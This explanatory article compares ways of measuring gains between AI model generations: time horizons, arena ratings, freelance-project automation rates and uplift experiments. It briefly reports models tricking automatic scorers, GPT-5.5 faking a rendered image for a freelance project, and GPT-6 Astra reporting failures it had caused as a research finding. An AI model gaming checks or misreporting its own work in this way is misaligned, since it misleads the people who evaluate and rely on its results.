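A 2026 extension of ECI keeps the S-shaped curve but gives each model four abilities. It also includes nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. One scale can't accommodate both people and models, because most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models have done the opposite. In the extension,

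expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d).

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and each a is the weight of the corresponding ability on the test. d is the test's difficulty, and c is the score guessing would give. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

The fit itself determines the four abilities, and its makers named them after the tests that depend on them most.

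| Ability | Typical tests | The best models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because no leading model has taken these tests |

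New models have kept raising the record on the first three abilities, with no sign of slowing. The first row may already be out of date, since just days later GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels.

The four-ability version predicts left-out scores much better than a one-ability version, but it needs more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test have a score. The average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities.

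Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the makers added two further assumptions. The first is that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The second is that a new release is probably better than the one before it, with a larger expected improvement if more time has passed. Data can outweigh the second assumption, but if a new model has few scores, part of its apparent gain over its predecessor comes from the assumption.

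Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those four the best models were still below the average adult on fluid intelligence.

### Ten human domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from many factor analyses of human test results. Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total score of 100% is meant to represent the abilities of a well-educated adult.

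GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. Most of the 30-point gain comes from reasoning about unfamiliar problems (up from 0 to 7 points), mathematics (from 4 to 10) and understanding and producing sound (from 0 to 6). General knowledge rises only from 8 to 9, and both models score 0 for storing new long-term memories.

The total is harder to interpret than the breakdown. A model with full marks in nine of ten equally weighted domains but no lasting memory would score 90%, yet it couldn't learn a new job over several weeks. It is also unclear whether categories of human ability suit language models. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort their tests into four abilities from the same theory, but their statistical model gave no interpretable solution.

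### The price of more detail

Dividing a result into several abilities makes each ability's score less certain. A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the questions are split equally among ten domains, a score of 80% in one domain has a standard error of 4 points. False alarms also become more likely. On 18 independent scales, at the usual 5% significance threshold, two equally good models have a 60% chance of appearing to differ on at least one.

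Profiles are also harder to communicate. ADeLe's 18 scales, the four abilities and the ten domains don't correspond to one another, so nobody can convert a gain on one profile into a gain on another. A reader who learns that a new model is better at six things, worse at two and unchanged at the rest still has to decide which matter for their work.

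## Can the difference be stated in hours of human work?

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than levels on an 18-part ability profile because it uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. At a 50% success rate, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, about 1.5 times the 1 hour 32 minutes of OpenAI's earlier o3, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

### How METR measures a time horizon

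METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions as the models. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is 2.5. Very slow attempts therefore count for less.
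2. The model attempts each task six times in a harness, up to a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers check suspicious successes, in case the model tricked the automatic scorer instead of doing the work.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to sixteen.
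4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the formula

chance of success = σ(b × log₂(H ÷ t)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope. The larger b is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling of task length, the formula gives these results:

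| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The 80% horizon is about half an hour. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope of 0.7 gives about two doublings, so 2 hours has to be halved about twice. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is just over a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

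With the example's slope of 0.7, doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success on any given task. If the old model finished a job half the time, the new one would finish it 67% of the time, which is a clear improvement, but it would still fail in about one attempt in three.

If two models have different slopes, the size of the gap between them depends on the success rate. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, so its slope was about 0.56. The order of two models can also change with the success rate. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes. Someone who needed dependable work on short tasks had reason to choose o3 or Claude Opus 4 over Grok 4.

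### What the hours do not mean

METR's graph of horizons against release dates is popular far beyond the field. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost it on social media, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The horizons themselves show much less than that, and in January 2026 METR published a note by Thomas Kwa responding to misinterpretations of them.

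The two hours in a 2-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, not the time the model works alone. AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Total running time is a separate measure. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October 2026. Several agents running at once can produce such a total without completing any long task.

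Completing many short tasks in a row doesn't give a model a long horizon either. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task in its suite is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

An 8-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an employee's work. The people METR times come to each task with little or no background, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project would often be much faster. Suppose a newcomer takes eight hours to fix a fault in a payment system, and the engineer who built the system takes two. METR would call this an 8-hour task, but a model that completes it saves the company only two hours of its engineer's time.

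METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when their work was judged as a whole rather than by a few automatic checks. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

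Even within the suite, the 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary in difficulty for the model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

### From one hour to 27

| Date | What METR published | 50% horizon of the leading model | Doubling time |
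|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original study | About 1 hour | About 7 months (2019 to 2025) |
| January 2026 | Revision with 228 tasks, up from 170 | 5 hours 20 minutes | About 4.3 months (since 2023) |
| February 2026 | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Not given |
| May 2026 | Notice about the limits of the tasks | Unreliable above 16 hours | Not given |
| November 2026 | Update with harder tasks | Up to 27 hours | About 3.6 months |

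The January revision widened the apparent gap between generations, although the models had not changed. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR says it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, partly because some descriptions were confusing or a model could easily trick the scorer. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, so the ratio between them grew from 25 to 61. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which also made recent progress look faster. It considers the new suite an improvement.

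The revision raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. This mattered little while models failed most long tasks, but it became a serious problem in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that she doesn't take the specific number literally, because the tasks were nearly saturated. She reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours at least some of the time. It is hard to tell where the curve crosses 50% with so few failures among the long tasks.

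In May, METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The underlying problem, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already identified, was that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Testing new releases also takes time. METR's list in May had no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody could use it to compare either model with its predecessor.

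The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses new and harder tasks. Public models reach up to 27 hours of human work on the tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Drawing a trend from the February and November results gives the wrong rate. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months is one doubling every seven to eight months, half the speed that Kinniment and colleagues report. The February figure was so uncertain that it could explain the whole discrepancy. The same model may also have a shorter horizon on the harder tasks. Either way, two horizons are comparable only if they come from the same set of tasks.

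The same caution applies to forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, she thought this was much too low. The 27-hour figure from November is close to her original forecast, but her forecast was for the old tasks, and nobody can reliably measure a horizon that long on them.

### How much of a gap is real?

METR's intervals are wide even for models whose horizons are well within the range of its task lengths. In the January revision, o3's horizon is 121 minutes (95% interval 74 to 201) and GPT-5's is 214 minutes (117 to 480), which is 1.8 times as long. If the errors in the two figures were unrelated, the interval for that ratio would run from about 0.7 to 4.2, so GPT-5 might be no better than o3. The true interval is probably narrower, since both models attempted the same tasks. The difference between GPT-4 and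 GPT-5 is unmistakable, but a single step between generations can still be too small for the method to measure well.

The testing software also adds some uncertainty. METR changed its software along with its tasks, and ran five models on the old tasks in both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 1.3 times as long as o3's in the old software and 2.1 times as long in the new. METR attributes most of the changes in its January estimates to the tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the software.

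Errors in the human times affect comparisons between models less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for failed human attempts, tasks that few people tried, and tasks that nobody completed. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 10 hours could be 4 hours or 23. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because doubling every human time would double both models' horizons and leave the ratio between them unchanged.

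The cancellation works only if the error is equally large for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests it might not be if, for example, METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time would also be wrong. Testing this would require data that METR has not published.

Tenfold increases in time horizon are not all equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty rose very little between 2 and 30 minutes, then came closer to the assumed steady rise. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than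 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes lies near the start of the flat stretch, so roughly the first ninefold of the 61-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 required little improvement in ability. The remaining sevenfold, from 30 minutes to GPT-5's 214, probably represents most of the real improvement. Hours have a natural zero and a natural unit, which ECI lacks, but equal ratios of hours don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability.

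### Tasks that need judgment

Every horizon so far has been measured on tasks whose results can be checked. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, because a program can immediately decide whether an attempt succeeded. A program can't judge the choice of a research direction this way, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Epoch AI's evidence that progress had accelerated came mainly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

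METR's November update therefore includes tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

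These results limit what the 27-hour figure can show. An evaluation designer might spend a few days on a proposal, about as long as the longest tasks that models now complete, yet the models' proposals failed. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but that improvement is harder to convert into hours. If the researchers reject every design, the success rate never reaches 50%, and the result depends partly on the researchers' own standards.

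### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In autumn 2026, AI companies began to publish how well their models perform on the companies' own research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

Naam compares the companies' figures with estimates that convert a model's ECI into a METR horizon. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the most capable models as of 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

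The largest ratios are mainly evidence against the extrapolation. Kinniment and colleagues' 27 hours is a 50% horizon, measured in November. An 80% horizon of nearly the same length in September is far beyond anything METR has measured. If the 50% horizon is between 4 times (as in the worked example) and 5.5 times (as for GPT-5) as long as the 80% horizon, then a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 5 to 7 hours. That is still 25 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so most of the discrepancy remains unexplained.

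OpenAI's own statements also differ widely. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two figures can both be right, because a model may complete some tasks that take days and still fail one in five that take a quarter of an hour, if the short ones include work it is bad at.

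The company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, contains results for tasks its researchers delegated to agents. The Rundown AI reports the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows are a rough calculation that places each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale and draws a curve of the kind METR uses through the two points.

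| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The same data can show rapid progress or hardly any, depending on which horizon is used. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The gap from METR's results also depends on this choice, since METR's 27 hours is only about 12 times OpenAI's implied 50% horizon.

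The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the results because they are extrapolated far beyond the two groups of tasks. If success on the longer tasks had been 30% in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have more than doubled, to 36 minutes, even though the agents would have done worse. The 50% horizon would have risen by only about ten minutes.

### Do the companies and METR measure the same thing?

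A horizon of 12 minutes on OpenAI's work in 2026 is shorter than the 25 minutes METR measured for GPT-5 in 2025. The figures differ because the tasks and the criteria for success differ, not because OpenAI's models have become worse. Anthropic has published a third measure, which The Rundown AI contrasts with OpenAI's.

| Source | Tasks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Self-contained test tasks with clear instructions | The result passes an automatic check |
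| OpenAI | Research tasks that staff chose to delegate | The agent finishes without anyone stepping in |
| Anthropic | Its own AI research and development, weighted by human working time | Claude does most of the task from a broad prompt, under human supervision |

By Anthropic's measure, which relies partly on ratings by Claude, the model led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That share can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because a task on which a person corrects the agent halfway may count as a success under Anthropic's measure and a failure under OpenAI's.

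METR's stated limits resolve much of Naam's objection. If horizons differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, a 33-fold gap between tidy tests and a company's daily research is not surprising. Part of the gap may also come from whose working time is used to label the tasks. OpenAI's tasks take its own staff two to four hours, but they might take METR's newcomers a day or more.

Some tasks in real work may also be impossible, which is one of the criticisms Naam responds to. Suppose that 15% of delegated tasks can't succeed, perhaps because the data they need don't exist. A model would then have to complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. For the model in the worked example, this would cut the 80% horizon from half an hour to under eight minutes, but the 50% horizon only from 2 hours to about 1 hour 24 minutes. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no model could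 have an 80% horizon. METR repairs or removes broken tasks when it finds them, so impossible tasks affect its results less.

The kind of task seems to matter more than its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of a trained model). The difference is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two groups of task lengths in October. Some of the coding tasks may also have been longer. Still, a horizon for "research" as a whole will shift whenever researchers change the mix of work they delegate.

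Such shifts make the internal trends hard to interpret. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from staff learning what to delegate. Success rates could also understate a new model's improvement if researchers give it harder work as soon as it arrives. OpenAI wrote in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. A fair comparison between two generations would give both the same sample of delegated work.

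Naam's point about growth is harder for METR's defenders to answer than the point about levels. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, starting from different horizons, which would mean that real work lags behind the tests by a roughly constant factor. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, so that the factor is increasing. If that continues, when the horizon on METR's tasks doubles, the horizon at work will less than double. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives some support to this reading. It finds that AI has automated some parts of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but has not significantly sped up the research as a whole.

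## Do votes, paid work and speed-up experiments show the difference more directly?

A time horizon measures the length of job a model can do, but not whether a customer would accept the result or how much time it would save. Researchers can test these things more directly by letting users vote on answers, giving models jobs that clients have already paid for, or timing people who work with different models. Some new models also do things no earlier model has done, such as proving a well-known conjecture.

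### Votes in a chat arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website where two unnamed models answer a visitor's request. The visitor votes for the better answer and only then sees the models' names. The site converts the votes into ratings, using the formula

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400)),

where d is A's rating minus B's. The formula comes from the Elo system for chess. Chess federations update a player's rating as new results come in, whereas the arena fits all its ratings to all the votes at once.

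| Rating lead | Expected share of votes | Votes needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% | About 4,600 |
| 20 points | 53% | About 1,200 |
| 50 points | 57% | About 190 |
| 100 points | 64% | About 50 |
| 200 points | 76% | About 15 |

The last column is a rough calculation of when a lead of that size would exceed its 95% margin of error. It ignores ties and assumes the two models face each other directly. Even a model 100 points behind wins more than a third of the votes.

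The size of a lead also depends on what visitors ask. Suppose both models handle 80% of requests well, so votes on those split evenly, and the newer model wins 85% of votes on the other, harder requests. It then wins 57% of all votes, a lead of about 50 points. If visitors made only the harder requests, its lead would be about 300 points.

Visitors vote for style as well as substance. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added the length and formatting of answers to the statistical model behind the arena's ratings to correct for their influence. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Without it, a new generation could gain points just by writing longer answers. Flattery and a confident tone are harder to correct for because they are harder to measure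 than length.

Votes are also limited by what the voters know. Most people can tell whether a recipe looks sensible, but few can find the faulty step in a long proof, and those who can't will probably prefer the proof that reads better. Once both models surpass the voter's knowledge of a subject, votes are weak evidence of which model is correct.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the arena's rules also favoured a few large companies. Developers could test several private versions of a model and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It advertised an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second with a rating of 1417. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

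The best of many private scores is partly due to luck. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, the two copies received ratings 17 points apart. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies will be rated about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. Developers can use this data to train for the arena. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in one model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated test built from arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

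The arena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since 2024. It also said that the experiment did not show a gain in human votes, because Arena-Hard uses a language model as the judge. Finally, it argued that a released model keeps collecting new votes, which gradually correct a rating that began too high by luck. This answers the point about luck well, but a company that tries 27 versions can also find the one whose manner voters actually like best, and new votes won't remove that advantage. If a developer tried two versions of its old model and 27 of its new one, part of the gap between their ratings would come from the extra tries.

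### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a client would accept a model's work. According to The Decoder, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real projects, worth $144,000 in total, that they collected from 358 verified freelancers. The work includes architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

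An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

The first five results below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last two come from Anthropic, which tested Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

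| Model or agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | About 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

The gap between the last two models is too large to be due to chance. If their errors were unrelated, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 12 to 28 points. The gap also fits Mowshowitz's advice to use Fable 5.2 for difficult or long tasks, since many of these projects are difficult or long.

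Comparisons across the whole table are less reliable, because the testers also improved the set-up over time. From GPT-5.5 onwards, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The testers say this review loop improved results. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, because its tokens cost more. Some of the rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 may therefore come from the new set-up, and only a test of Opus 4.6 under the same conditions would show how much.

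News reports gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, based on the 218 of 240 projects tested before US export controls interrupted the test. 新智元 reports that the score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed the other 22. The later figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, so the testers probably completed the set.

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, which people had given an average rate of 3.3%. Its rates for newer models were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it would have made a two- to threefold improvement look five- to sixfold. Part of the problem is that judging the work requires the same skills as doing it. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image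 generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model, which contained a crude, untextured shape.

Models' success rates on the projects did not fall as the human working time rose, and if anything they rose slightly. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. The curve used to calculate a time horizon would therefore fit these results badly, because it is based on the assumption that longer work is harder.

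### Work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its own staff's work, using 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

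In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best of the models they tested. On average, their work met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee, but Epoch would have rejected each piece or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

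Hong's November trial repeated the exercise with six models, including the two leaders on ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of the six met the employee standard.

Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41% of freelance projects but failed all 11 of Epoch's tasks. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with an independent 41% chance of success on each task would fail all 11 only about once in 350 trials. The difference probably comes from the tasks and how they are judged. A freelance brief usually comes with the files the job needs, and the result has to match one professional's work. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context, choose what is worth investigating and recognise when its own result makes no sense. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

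The two results also measure different things. An automation rate of 41.3% means the evaluators preferred the freelancer's work on the other 58.7% of projects. Such a model may still save money for a client who can check each delivery, but it doesn't replace a worker if the employer has to check and repair most of its work.

Epoch also removes tasks that models can already do. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The Remote Labor Index keeps the projects that models complete, so progress raises the score. In Epoch's trial, progress can also shorten the task list, leaving only tasks that every model still fails.

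A pass mark that no model reaches can't measure the difference between two generations. Fable 5.1 failed in October and Fable 5.2 failed in November, which is consistent with a large improvement or none. The share of requirements that each model meets is more informative if both attempt the same tasks. Even then, 11 tasks are too few to measure a small gain, and most of the gain may come from the easiest requirements.

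### Two models, one research task

The most direct way to compare two models at work is to give similar people the same job and change only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) as much as possible.

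People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in 8 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This figure measures uplift, the gain in speed or quality that people get from working with a model. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes it unlikely that the faster group simply had better programmers. If participants' working times typically differ by a factor of about 1.65, a measured speed-up of 1.8 would have a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 2.8 with ten people per model, and from about 1.4 to 2.2 with 40. These figures are illustrative and assume a simple comparison of working times, but they show why a pilot can be large enough to establish that one model helps more than another, yet too small to measure precisely how much more.

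The design also avoids a problem that spoiled an earlier METR experiment. From August 2025, METR paid 57 open-source developers to work on tasks of their own choosing and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason (METR, 2026). One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. In the new pilot, nobody had to give up AI, because the comparison group worked with the older model.

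In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. In the later experiment, ten of the same developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. If both estimates are accurate, the newer tools made developers about 1.45 times as fast as the older ones did. But the intervals overlap, and METR considers the later data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown.

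A speed-up of 1.8 need not mean a much better result in the same working time. If every doubling of working time cuts the script's running time by 10%, a 1.8-fold speed-up cuts it by about 9%. If every doubling halves the running time, the same speed-up cuts it by about 45%. The speed-up may also depend on the target, since one model could help people find the obvious improvements quickly and another could help more with the difficult ones that remain.

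One task also can't represent research as a whole, especially one whose result a program can check in moments. If such work takes a quarter of a researcher's time and the rest is no faster than before, a 1.8-fold speed-up on it makes the researcher only about 1.13 times as fast overall. To estimate a general speed-up between generations, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on many kinds of task.

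The same two models were much further apart on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5's score was nearly four times that of Opus 4.6. That comparison includes the change of set-up, but the two tests could show different gaps even under identical conditions, because a person can correct the weaker model's mistakes in METR's experiment, whereas a single serious mistake on the Remote Labor Index can make the whole project fail.

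### Gains that people report

Surveys are much cheaper to run than experiments and usually produce larger numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The median answer for the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how the question was worded.

These answers compare working with AI to working without it, so they don't directly measure a difference between generations. One question comes closer. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, which implies that a year of new models and tools raised that value about 1.5-fold. But they gave both estimates in the same survey, so they had to remember how much the older models had helped.

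People are poor judges of such gains. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The models and people's experience with them have changed since then, so surveys may now be less wrong. But METR's own staff, who know about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see the finished work, it was confident that the person had overstated the gain.

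Even an accurate report of a speed-up can mislead, because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher used to spend four hours a day on coding and four on other work. AI cuts the coding to one hour, so the old day's work now takes five hours, and the speed-up is 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6. The researcher spends the three spare hours on charts and tools that would have taken 30 hours by hand. The whole new day would have taken 38 hours without AI, a speed-up of 4.75. METR (2026) argues that the increase in value lies between these two figures, because people now do things that weren't worth 30 hours of their time.

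This helps explain why reports differ so much. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported productivity gain of about fourfold, METR's survey gives one of about twofold, and both sources advise caution.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the gain from output instead of opinion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and applied a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function. By this estimate, a researcher's output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8.

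The same formula can compare two periods. In late 2025, when Kwa thinks Anthropic probably had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, code output per person was 2.5 times its old level. In early 2026, when Anthropic had Mythos Preview, it was 5.8 times the old level. The square roots are about 1.6 and 2.4, so the move to the newer model would have raised researchers' output by roughly half.

Lines of code are a questionable measure, though. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa also notes that METR staff now generate a lot of barely useful code that they would never write by hand. After considering such problems, Kwa estimates the total gain from coding agents at Anthropic at about 2.5 times, but adds that others at METR disagree.

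### The first success

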